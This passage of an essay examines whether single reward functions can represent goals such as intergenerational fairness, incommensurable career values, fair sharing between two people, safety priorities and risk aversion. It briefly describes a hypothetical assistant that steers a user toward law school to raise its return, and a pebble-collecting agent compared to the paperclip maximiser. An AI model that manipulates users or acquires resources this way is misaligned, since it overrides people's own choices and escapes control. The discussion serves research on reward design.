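| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that the individual and combined preferences satisfy the classical axioms and stay consistent over time. He also assumes that the combined preference is indifferent whenever every individual is. The combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values. Suppose the impatient person prefers one future to another and everyone else is indifferent between them. Delaying both futures by one step multiplies the difference in their value by the impatient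 person's discount factor, so the combined preference must use that factor. The same argument for the patient person requires a different factor. No Markov reward can satisfy both requirements, even though each person's own reward is Markov.

The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step, so that the weights depend on the past. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The state needs only one extra number per objective, or just a count of the steps so far if the discount factors are constant, as they are here. Pitis leaves open which discount the combined preference should use and calls this a normative question.

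This makes the agent consistent, but it gives control to whoever set the weights at the start. After ten steps, the patient objective's weight is about 357 times the impatient one's, even if both started equal. When the method is applied to generations, the first generation's plan binds all the others. Pitis objects that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, and suggests "historical discounting", which gradually replaces old weights with current ones. In one example, the agent's tastes change over the first ten steps, until it values play only once every ten steps. With a moderate version of historical discounting, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the first decision maker's standards, this plan is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.2, while ignoring the old weights entirely gives 2.635.

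### When choices change who will exist

Population is constant in Ramsey's model and in the infinite streams in Lauwers's survey. But policies on energy or land can affect how many people are born and who they are. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion people with a welfare of 5 each and another to 20 billion with 3 each. Total welfare is 50 billion under the first and 60 billion under the second, so a reward based on total welfare is higher under the second policy, while one based on average welfare is higher under the first. Broome's method subtracts a fixed amount per person, and the ranking depends on that amount. If it is 2, the totals become 30 billion and 20 billion, and the first policy ranks higher.

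The choice of γ doesn't settle this disagreement, because it arises within a single generation. The Pareto principle is also harder to apply when a policy changes who is born. The people who live under the policy's bad effects might not have existed otherwise, so it may not make any particular person worse off. A reward for each generation's welfare avoids this difficulty by counting whoever is alive at the time. Stern and coauthors (2018) extend equal treatment to populations of variable and uncertain size using a version of the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose a policy without knowing who they will be.

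## Choosing between careers: values that may not be comparable

A return is a single number, so it ranks any two outcomes as better, worse or equal. The disagreements about future generations were over which numbers to use, but some choices within a single life may not fit any numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, so suppose a designer gives both a return of 5. A slightly better-paid legal career would then have to get a higher return than music, but a small raise doesn't seem to make law the better career.

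### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to Raz's example, it runs as follows:

1. Law is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law with an extra $1,000 is better than law.
3. Law with an extra $1,000 is not better than music.
4. Law and music are therefore not equally good, since anything better than law would then also be better than music.

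Someone might reject the third step and say that $1,000 does make one career better than the other. Chang has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular sum. It uses a series of legal careers whose pay rises gradually, from one clearly worse than music to one clearly better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary law must be neither worse nor better than music. It can't be exactly as good either, because then 50 cents more would make it better and 50 cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

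Philosophers describe such cases with three terms that are easy to confuse. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) calls two things incommensurable if no common unit measures both. They may still be easy to rank. For example, a lifetime achievement adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, even if no unit measures both. Two things are incomparable if no relation of value holds between them. Two comparable things are on a par if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The encyclopedia uses "incommensurable" only for pairs in which neither is better and the two aren't equally good.

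| Relation | Difference in value | Fitting response, according to Chang |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Favors one option | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | Zero | Pick either, for example by tossing a coin |
| On a par | Not zero, but favors neither | Commit to one |
| Incomparable | None, not even zero | Choose without guidance from reasons |

To show that parity exists, Chang has to show that some of these hard cases are comparable. Suppose the music career gets worse in small steps until it is clearly worse than law. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, we can retrace the steps and conclude that the original music career was also comparable to law. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". It resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain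 never seems to destroy a heap of sand, though removing enough of them does. The objection is a bigger problem for parity than for the small-improvement argument. Either way, a single utility function can't represent parity or incomparability.

### A set of utility functions

Completeness requires a ranking of every pair of options. Robert Aumann considered it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory without it. In this theory, a preferred option always has a higher utility, but one option can have a higher utility than another without being preferred to it. Aumann (1964) corrected two of the theorems, which needed stronger assumptions.

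Later work replaced the single utility function with a set of them, as in Dubra, Maacheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for a finite number of outcomes. If a preference satisfies the other classical axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

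p is at least as good as q if and only if the average of u under p is at least its average under q, for every u in U.

Here p and q are lotteries. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The preference is complete only if a single function can represent it.

For example, suppose a woman's set consists of two utility functions and all their mixtures. One gives more weight to security and the other to creative work:

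| Career | Security-weighted | Creativity-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 4 |
| Law with a small raise | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Music | 4 | 6 |
| Temporary office job | 3 | 3 |

An agent acting for her can rule out the office job and accept the raise, because both functions agree on these points. It can't rank law against music, with or without the small raise. If the raise were worth more than 2, the agent could rank law above music, because law would score higher on both functions. The small-improvement argument therefore works only for smaller improvements.

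The set of utility functions also determines some of her preferences between gambles. The philosopher Caspar Hare compares two offers that depend on a coin toss. Applied to this example, one offer gives her law with a raise on heads and music with a raise on tails. The other gives her music on heads and law on tails, both without a raise. However the coin lands, she has no preference between the two results. But the first offer averages 5.5 under both functions and the second averages 5, so she must prefer the first. Hare accepts this conclusion and advises people to "take the sugar". Philosophers still disagree about it, and anyone who uses a set of utilities in this way sides with Hare.

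In reinforcement learning, each function in the set would need its own rewards and its own return. The agent could discard any policy that does worse than another on every return. Several policies would usually remain, and the agent could no longer choose between them by the usual rule of taking the action with the highest expected return. The economist Amartya Sen considers a choice justified if the option is no worse than any other, and all the remaining policies meet that standard. The agent could also ask the person. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that asking is insufficient in many settings, and that agents that optimize several objectives can't identify incommensurable options in the first place.

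### Ignorance, vagueness and forced choice

A skeptic could argue that the choice is hard only because the person doesn't know which career is better. Chang answers with the example of someone who tastes coffee and tea, finds that neither tastes better, and still finds neither better when the tea is slightly improved. This person doesn't seem to lack any relevant knowledge. The argument is weaker for careers, because nobody can try forty years of each.

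If the woman's difficulty is ignorance about which of her two utility functions is correct, each option could also be given a single number. Suppose she thinks the two functions are equally likely to be correct. Averaging them gives 5 for law, 5 for music and 5.5 for law with a raise, so she should choose law with the raise. If she still hesitates after thinking it through, then either she has no definite probabilities or her difficulty isn't ignorance.

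John Broome and others attribute hard cases to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and "better" may likewise have borderline cases. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but his argument relies on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples. Vagueness alone is a simpler explanation than a fourth relation of value, but it doesn't produce a unique reward function. If "better career" is vague, a designer can make it precise in several acceptable ways, so the result is again a set of utilities.

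The two explanations differ in what they allow the designer to do next. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that if it is indeterminate which option is better, it is rational to settle the matter arbitrarily. She considers this a reason to reject the vagueness view, since people don't treat choosing a career as arbitrary. But a designer who accepts the view could choose any one of the acceptable utilities.

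Economists often infer preferences from choices, and the woman must eventually choose a career. If she becomes a musician, that one choice shows only that she didn't consider music worse than law, not that she preferred it. A series of choices shows more. If she sometimes chooses law over music and at other times chooses music even when law comes with a raise, no fixed utility function explains both choices, unless some of them are mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) cites experiments indicating that people do have incomplete preferences.

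Choosing may also create a preference that wasn't there before. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one, which gives them a new reason to stick with it. A reward function can represent this if the state records the commitment, but it can't determine which commitment the person should make.

### Switching careers at a loss

Incomplete preferences seem to expose people to a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Suppose the woman is a musician, with utilities of 4 and 6. She may switch to a legal career with a small pay cut, worth 5.5 and 3.5, because neither job is better. For the same reason, she may then switch to a music career with a small pay cut, worth 3.5 and 5.5, which is worse than her first job on both measures. If she now pays to return to her original job, she ends up where she began, with less money. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses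 this kind of argument, known as a money pump, to defend completeness.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have shown how an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences. The agent must never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the woman can leave music for the slightly worse legal career, but she must then refuse the slightly worse music career because she has already given up a better music career.

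Her choices now look as if she maximizes the security-weighted utility, but they would have looked as if she maximizes the creativity-weighted one if she had refused the first offer. Her preferences did not determine in advance which utility she would appear to maximize, so the rule prevents the loss while leaving her preferences incomplete.

An agent that follows the rule must remember the options it has turned down, though it can forget any that are worse than another on the list. Its choices then depend on its past. Another woman who started out in the less well-paid legal job could accept the offer that the first must refuse, even though both have the same job and the same options ahead of them. Gustafsson's argument excludes this use of the past because it assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Broome thinks that a person should normally stick to a decision,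 but that she may also change her mind and end up worse off without being irrational, provided she disowns the earlier choice. The money pump therefore gives an agent with incomplete preferences a good reason to remember what it has rejected, but only a weak reason to complete those preferences, unless one already agrees that the past is irrelevant.

### A limit on reward

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that the reward hypothesis can hold only for goals without incomparable or incommensurable values, because a Markov reward requires completeness. Their examples include comparing happiness with justice, and a walk on the beach with breakfast. They recommend that designers learn what each axiom excludes and consider other ways of describing goals, without abandoning reward.

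The claim about incommensurability depends on more than completeness. A person could rank every career from best to worst and still have no unit for measuring the differences between them. That unit comes from her break-even points between gambles, so it also depends on independence and continuity. A reward function requires all of these axioms, so Abel and colleagues' conclusion still holds.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Ruth Chang's framework for AI, which recognizes that two options, such as different job candidates, may be on a par. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that AI designed on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another will be misaligned with human values.

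How much this matters depends on the agent's task. A robot that collects cans never has to compare law with music. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a particular context, so a reward can work well there. They warn against adding up such rewards across contexts. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 10 for helping a user apply to law school and 6 for helping the user prepare for a music audition. It can increase its return by persuading the user to apply to law school, although the user does not prefer law to music.

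They propose making the assistant's own preferences incomplete. It would rank one trajectory against another only if the user makes the same requests at the same times in both. It would still try to help with whichever request it received, but it would have no consistent reason to influence the request. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

### The reasons behind a preference

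Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that even complete preferences show only which options someone favors, not why. Suppose two students prefer law to music equally strongly, one because she has to support her parents and the other because she thinks she lacks musical talent. An inheritance might change the first student's mind, and winning a competition might change the second's. A utility function that records only their rankings of the present options can't predict either change. Utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

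The best reply is to build the reasons into the reward. A designer can treat values such as supporting one's family, helpfulness or beauty as features, score each option on every feature, and add the weighted scores. The two students would then have different reward functions that happen to agree about the present options, and each would respond correctly to the new facts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favor of this approach but consider it insufficient. They point out that judging whether something is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do, not just detecting an observable feature. This makes the reward harder to compute, but a reward can still express the value, since a feature can be the result of any computation. They also suggest that language models may already approximate many such concepts. It is harder to answer their objection that adding the features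 still assumes a person can always trade one value off against another, and that the weights don't explain why a particular trade-off is right.

They propose modeling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options against each value separately, combines the evaluations as far as possible, and then decides, perhaps with some pairs of options still unranked. They would design AI systems to meet standards suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy the user's preferences.

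Such a standard may itself be a reward. For example, a designer could reward a career adviser for describing law and music accurately, whichever one the client chooses. This reward ranks everything the adviser might do without ranking the two careers. But it only measures the quality of the advice, so it doesn't determine how much either career would add to the client's life.

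## Sharing benefits between two people: fairness and weighted sums

Dividing benefits between people can be hard to express as a reward even when every benefit is easy to measure. Suppose a household robot has ten steps and at each step can help either Ann or Ben. Each act of help is worth 1 to the person who gets it, and there is no discounting. If the robot always helps Ann, the benefits to Ann and Ben are (10, 0). If it always helps Ben, they are (0, 10), and if it takes turns, they are (5, 5).

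Many people would consider the even split best. The obvious way to build a single reward is to give Ann's benefits a weight v and Ben's a weight w, and add them up:

(10, 0) scores 10v
(0, 10) scores 10w
(5, 5) scores 5v + 5w

The even split's score is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. If v is larger, always helping Ann scores highest, and if w is larger, always helping Ben does. If the weights are equal, all three splits tie. Scoring each split by how much the person with less gets gives 0, 0 and 5, which ranks the even split first, as no choice of weights can.

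### When several rewards reduce to one

Replacing several reward functions with a single one is known as scalarization. Skalse and Abate prove that weighted sums are the only way to do it. They start with k reward functions and an objective, which is any rule that ranks policies using only their expected returns under those k rewards. Suppose some single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as the objective, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. Then there are weights w₁ to wₖ for which this reward does so too:

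R(s, a) = w₁ × R₁(s, a) + ... + wₖ × Rₖ(s, a)

The proof uses the fact that expected returns are weighted sums of discounted visits, as in the example of the two cloths. If two policies have equal returns under all k rewards, the objective ranks them equally, so the single reward must also give them equal returns. Because policies may choose actions at random, their discounted visits fill a continuous region, so weighted sums are the only possibility.

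The theorem rules out four common objectives, except in special cases:

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a single reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | By the lowest of the expected returns | The same reward gives the lowest return under every policy |
| Lexicographic | By the first return, with later ones only breaking ties | All rewards that distinguish policies rank them in the same or exactly opposite order |
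| Threshold | By how many returns reach their minimum | No minimum separates any two policies |
| Constrained | By the second return, among policies whose first return reaches a minimum | Every policy reaches the minimum, none exceeds it, or both rewards rank policies alike |

The threshold objective is the simplest example of a goal that a single reward can't represent. It grades a policy by how many of two minimums it reaches, and a policy can reach neither, one or both, so there are only three grades. But if a single reward gives two policies different returns, random mixtures of them produce every return in between, and therefore infinitely many grades.

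These results hold under the strict standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. The same paper finds similar limits for goals that involve risk or keeping options open.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with an older one about society, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Utilitarians judge an action by the total well-being it produces. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, philosophers such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding up for granted. The economist John Harsanyi derived it from three premises:

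1. Each person has a utility function, and prefers gambles with higher expected utility.
2. The group as a whole also has such a utility function.
3. If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, they are equally good for the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The premises don't fix the weights, which can even be negative. Negative weights are ruled out if we add the premise that a gamble is better for the group if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Harsanyi argued for equal weights in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. He imagined someone who chooses between social situations and has an equal chance of being anyone in the chosen one. That person's expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities.

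Extending Harsanyi's theorem to reinforcement learning took some work because the theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes and considers every possible gamble between them. In reinforcement learning, an agent may face infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible gambles between them.

A group can prefer the even split under Harsanyi's theorem. The group's utility is a sum of people's utilities for whole outcomes, and a person's tenth benefit may add less utility than the first. If n benefits have a utility of √n, then (5, 5) is worth √5 + √5, or about 4.47, while (10, 0) is worth only about 3.16. A reward function can express this only if the state records how many benefits each person has already had, because the first is worth 1 and the tenth about 0.16.

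This explains a preference for sharing only if each extra benefit matters less to the person receiving it than the one before. If the tenth benefit is worth as much to Ann as the first, an equally weighted sum again gives (10, 0) and (5, 5) the same value. Anyone who still prefers the even split cares about how utility is distributed as well as how much there is.

### Fair chances and fair results

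In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection to Harsanyi. Suppose only Ann or Ben can receive a benefit, and either outcome would be equally good for the group. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for the benefit is exactly as good as giving it to Ann, even though the toss gives Ben a fair chance. Diamond accepted independence for an individual's choices but rejected it for society's, because society may also care about how it reaches an outcome.

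Four ways of distributing the ten benefits show what is at stake:

| Policy | Expected benefits | Lower of the two expected benefits | Average benefit of whoever ends up with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help Ann | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once and always help the winner | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | (5, 5) | 5 | 3.77 |
| Take turns | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

An equally weighted sum gives all four policies a score of 10. The third column measures fairness in expected returns, which Skalse and Abate's worst-off objective uses. The last column measures fairness in realized returns, what people actually end up with. Diamond's objection concerns the first two policies, and only fairness in expected returns distinguishes them. Someone who thinks the single toss is unfair because the loser gets nothing cares about fairness in realized returns.

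Skalse and Abate explain their result using an agent whose best choice may depend on how much of each reward it has already received. This explanation fits realized returns better than expected returns. A robot designed to equalize expected returns needs no memory, since it can toss a coin at every step.

The two kinds of fairness also require different fixes. For realized returns, the designer only needs to add a record to the state of who is ahead and by how much. The reward can then be 1 whenever the robot helps the person who is behind, and 0 otherwise. The return equals the final benefit of whoever has less, so taking turns earns 5 and always helping Ann earns 0.

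Recording who received what can't give the single toss a higher expected return than both alternatives, because its expected return is the average of the returns for always helping Ann and always helping Ben. To favor the toss, the designer would have to record the toss itself. "Ben lost a fair toss" and "the robot passed Ben over" would then be different outcomes, and the first could have a higher reward. This is compatible with independence, but the designer must decide which procedures are fair and how much reward to give a fair chance. The designer must also limit that reward to one toss per decision, or the robot could get more reward by tossing coins for no reason.

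### A guaranteed minimum

A designer might instead tell the robot to help Ann as much as possible while guaranteeing Ben a minimum. This makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process. Bowling and colleagues use an example with two actions, L and R, to show that such goals can violate independence and continuity. In a simplified version, the robot acts twice. Each L adds 2 to Ann's total and subtracts 1 from Ben's, while each R adds 1 to Ben's total and leaves Ann's unchanged. The robot must maximize Ann's expected total without letting Ben's expected total fall below zero.

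| Actions | Ann's total | Ben's total | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then L | 4 | −2 | No |
| R, then L | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| R, then R | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The robot prefers RL to LL, because LL breaks the rule about Ben. Now suppose each option is instead the heads outcome of a coin toss, with RR on tails. The gamble with RL gives Ann 1 and Ben 1 on average, and the gamble with LL gives Ann 2 and Ben 0. Both gambles meet the minimum, and the second is better for Ann, so the robot now prefers the gamble with LL. This reversal violates independence, because both gambles give RR on tails.

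Continuity fails too. RL is better than RR, which is better than LL, so continuity requires some gamble between RL and LL to be exactly as good as RR. But any chance of LL, however small, pushes Ben's average below zero and makes the gamble worse than RR. With no chance of LL, the gamble is RL, which is better than RR.

The problem could lie with either the goal or the axioms. Bowling and colleagues think it lies with the goal. Their argument uses sequential consistency, a weaker condition that follows from independence and that they think is much harder to reject. It requires that what is best after a given history not depend on other histories that could have happened instead. Suppose the robot chooses "LL on heads, RR on tails" and the coin lands heads. Ben now loses 2, which the rule would have forbidden without the toss. The rule allows the loss only because Ben would have gained if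 the coin had landed tails.

This is a strong argument if the minimum is meant to protect Ben from harm. The designer should then limit Ben's actual outcome, for instance by penalizing LL heavily. A limit on the average makes more sense when the same gamble is repeated many times, as with a monthly energy budget, because gains and losses largely cancel out.

The argument is weaker for fair chances. After Ann wins a coin toss, the robot has to remember that Ben had a fair chance. Otherwise, maximizing the lower of the two expected benefits would lead it to toss the coin again. So what might have happened seems relevant to whether Ben has a complaint, unless the state already includes the toss.

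Miura also uses minimums, as passing marks for the two cloths, but does not maximize anything. Here, if Ann and Ben must each have an expected benefit of at least 4, taking turns is acceptable and always helping the same person is not. More generally, a list of rewards with minimums can pick out the acceptable policies if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same visits as a mixture of acceptable ones. For policies that never choose at random, such a list always exists as long as no acceptable policy has exactly the same visits as an unacceptable one.

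This makes several rewards far more expressive than one, but the construction could be impractical. It may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, which can number in the billions, although fewer often suffice. Miura gives no algorithm for checking whether suitable rewards exist. The minimums only separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, so the robot can't use them to identify the best acceptable policy.

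### Strict priorities

Shakerinava and colleagues keep independence and drop only continuity, to allow for an outcome too terrible to risk at all. For the household robot, this might be a serious injury to Ben. Each plan then gets two numbers. The first depends on the probability of avoiding the injury. The second is an expected return, which matters only when two plans are equally safe.

Compare three plans:

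| Plan | Risk of injury | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 |
| B | 1% | 50 |
| C | 0.9% | 0 |

If safety has strict priority, C is best, followed by A and then B. A single reward with a penalty for injury gives the same order only if the penalty is above 100,000, because the risks of A and C differ by 0.001. If that difference were ten times smaller, the penalty would have to be above a million. No finite penalty is large enough for every possible difference, but a known environment with finitely many policies has a smallest difference, so a large enough penalty works there. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

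Strict priorities give up only one axiom, and this has a practical advantage over constraints. With constraints, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, and it may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with strict priorities, some policy that uses no randomness or memory is best from every starting state. Their proof assumes each priority has a discount below 1. Their safety model gives a disaster the same weight whenever it happens, so the proof doesn't directly cover that model when a task has no end.

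Computing the best policy is harder than with one reward. In the safety model, rewards collected before a disaster don't count, so a reward of 10 followed by a 20% risk of disaster adds only 8 to the second number. The two numbers have to be calculated together, while earlier work typically discounted each one separately.

Learned risk estimates are almost never exactly equal, so a robot that compared them strictly would hardly ever consider its second priority. One earlier algorithm allows some slack in each priority, but this lets the robot trade small amounts of safety for reward again. Shakerinava and colleagues propose no new algorithms and say the computation is still challenging.

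They also acknowledge that goals with no acceptable trade-offs may be uncommon. Strict priority is a poor way to share ordinary benefits. If Ann came first, the robot would have to give up any benefit to Ben, however large, for the slightest gain to Ann.

### Is a single reward enough?

The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider debate about whether intelligent agents need more than one reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximization of reward. Their best argument is that an agent pursuing a single goal in a complex environment needs many abilities and has to make them work together. Early research on the board game Go treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and combining the solutions was very difficult. AlphaZero, which received +1 for a win and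 −1 for a loss, learned to balance attack with defence without a separate reward for either.

Silver and colleagues add that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem also solves special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that several rewards are the general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. Their best theoretical argument is that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose taking turns wastes time, so that Ann and Ben get only 4 each. If the weights add up to 1, this compromise scores 4, while always helping the person with the larger weight scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the compromise score highest.

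The strength of this argument depends on which kind of fairness matters. Tossing a coin between the two extremes gives Ann and Ben 5 each on average, so if only expected returns matter, the toss is better for both than the compromise. If neither person should end up with nothing, the compromise is better, but no weighted sum of the benefits selects it. A single reward function could still select it if the state records what each person has received.

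Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals have many objectives, such as food and water, whose importance changes with hunger and thirst. This argument is less convincing, because a single reward can depend on a state that includes hunger and thirst. Their practical arguments are stronger. Suppose Ann falls ill and the family decides that her benefits should count double. A robot that has learned Ann's and Ben's benefits separately can adapt almost immediately, while one that has learned only from their sum may have to learn again. The first robot can also explain the trade-off it made, which makes its mistakes easier to correct.

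Safety is another concern. To illustrate how a simple reward could produce general intelligence, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for each round pebble it collects and eventually learns to build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the superintelligent machine in a well-known thought experiment that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They admit that using several rewards wouldn't guarantee control over such a machine, but they expect it to make the machine's decisions easier to inspect.

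Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask how abilities arise, not whether rewards can express every goal. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation. An agent could therefore become highly capable by maximizing a single reward, even one that leaves out what Ann and Ben consider fair.

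## Avoiding gambles and keeping options open

Many people would rather have a sure 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. If these numbers are an agent's rewards, maximizing the expected return means taking the gamble. Economists usually explain the cautious choice with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the amount grows. If utility is the square root of the amount, the sure 5 has a utility of √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √11 + ½ × √0, or about 1.66.

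For a single payoff, a designer can use its square root as the reward. This fails when payoffs arrive one at a time and the person cares about the total. Nine payments of 1 and one payment of 9 are equally good to that person, but rewarding the square root of each payment gives the nine small payments a total reward of 9 and the large one a reward of 3.

### Same ranking, same gambles

Skalse and Abate prove that no other choice of rewards solves this problem. Take two reward functions with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and call their returns G₁ and G₂. If γ is at least 0.5 and both returns rank all trajectories in the same order, then there are numbers a and b, with b above 0, such that for every trajectory

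G₁ = b × G₂ + a

G₁ is then an affine function of G₂, so the two returns differ only in their zero point and unit. Neither affects which gambles are worth taking, so a designer can't make an agent more cautious without also changing how it ranks outcomes that are certain. This rules out the standard utility functions for risk aversion.

For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and three actions earn 0, 5 and 10. Taking the best action once and the worst one forever after gives a return of 10. Taking the middle action forever gives 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., which is also 10. A second reward function must preserve this tie. If it still gives 0 and 10 to the worst and best actions, it has to give 5 to the middle one. A concave version that gave the middle action 7 would raise the return from repeating it to 14 and break the tie. When γ is at least 0.5, any action between the best and worst, repeated forever,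 ties with some sequence of those two.

The theorem needs some condition on γ, but Skalse and Abate leave open whether it needs this one. At γ = 0.3, an early difference in reward outweighs all later differences combined, so rewards of 0, 5 and 10 rank all trajectories in the same order as rewards of 0, 5.5 and 10. This exception matters little in practice, since designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

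The theorem also covers every trajectory, including those that the environment makes impossible. If only one route leads to each state, the whole past can be inferred from the state, and a designer can give the possible trajectories any returns she likes. A single payoff is the simplest case. But the designer must know the environment in detail, and the same rewards may produce different behavior in a different environment.

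A third assumption is that γ is fixed. Bowling and colleagues' formula lets the discount vary from step to step, which makes room for one kind of risk aversion. Suppose payoffs are never negative and a total of x has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.1x). A payoff of r followed by further payoffs that total y then has a utility of

1 − e^(−0.1(r + y)) = (1 − e^(−0.1r)) + e^(−0.1r) × (1 − e^(−0.1y))

The utility of a sequence of rewards is the first reward plus a discount times the utility of the rest. The sure 5 has a utility of 0.39 and the gamble 0.33, so the agent declines the gamble. Its past winnings scale both numbers by the same factor, so they never change its choice. This is a strong assumption about people, who may accept a gamble when rich that they would refuse when poor.

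*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) studies dynamic programming, which finds the best policy by working backward from the end of a task. It shows that in tasks of fixed length, without discounting or a record of past winnings in the state, the only continuous objectives dynamic programming can optimize exactly are the average return and exponential utilities like this one. If the payoffs themselves are discounted, even the exponential case requires a different utility at each step. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) found no earlier table-based algorithm for learning the best unchanging policy in the discounted case.

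### A penalty for variance

Another way to express caution is to subtract a penalty for the variance of the total. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between actions that earn 0 and 1. If both chance rewards are equally likely and the penalty is three times the variance, the policies score as follows:

| Second action | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score |
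|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Take the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take the same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best action depends on what the agent has already won. But under a Markov reward, at least one of the best policies always ignores the past. So if the state is the same after either first reward, no Markov reward can make the third policy better than all others. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom and point out that state augmentation overcomes it. If the state also records the first reward, for example, the designer can give a reward of 1 for ending with a total of exactly 1.

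This makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't rank all policies correctly. Suppose the agent takes 1 after a 0 and tosses a coin after a 1. Its total averages 1.25 with a variance of 0.1875, so it scores about 0.69. This policy is an even mixture of the first and third policies in the table, but it scores lower than both. Its expected return would be halfway between theirs under any reward function, so no reward function can reproduce the ranking, whatever information the state includes.

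The penalty itself may be the problem. Once the agent has won 1, no uncertainty remains, and a sure total of 2 scores higher than a sure total of 1. An agent that had planned to take 0 would now prefer to take 1. Sticking to the plan means giving up a free reward only because the first reward could have been lower. For someone who dislikes low totals rather than variation, a concave utility of the total is a better choice, because giving up a free reward never increases it.

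### Putting the running total in the state

The designer can use such a utility by rewarding each change in it, as in earlier sections, but the state now needs to include only the running total, not the whole history. If the utility is the square root of the total, nine payments of 1 earn a combined reward of 3, the same as one payment of 9. The agent chooses the sure 5 over the gamble until it has won about 10, and then it gambles.

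Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this total the stock, an idea they credit to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). With discounting, they divide the stock by γ after each step to keep past rewards in proportion to later ones. They prove that a reward defined on this enlarged state can express an objective only if the objective is the average of some utility of the return and multiplying all returns by γ never changes a preference. In tasks that never end, their guarantee also requires a limit on how steep the utility is. The square root is infinitely steep at 0, so the guarantee covers it only in tasks that end.

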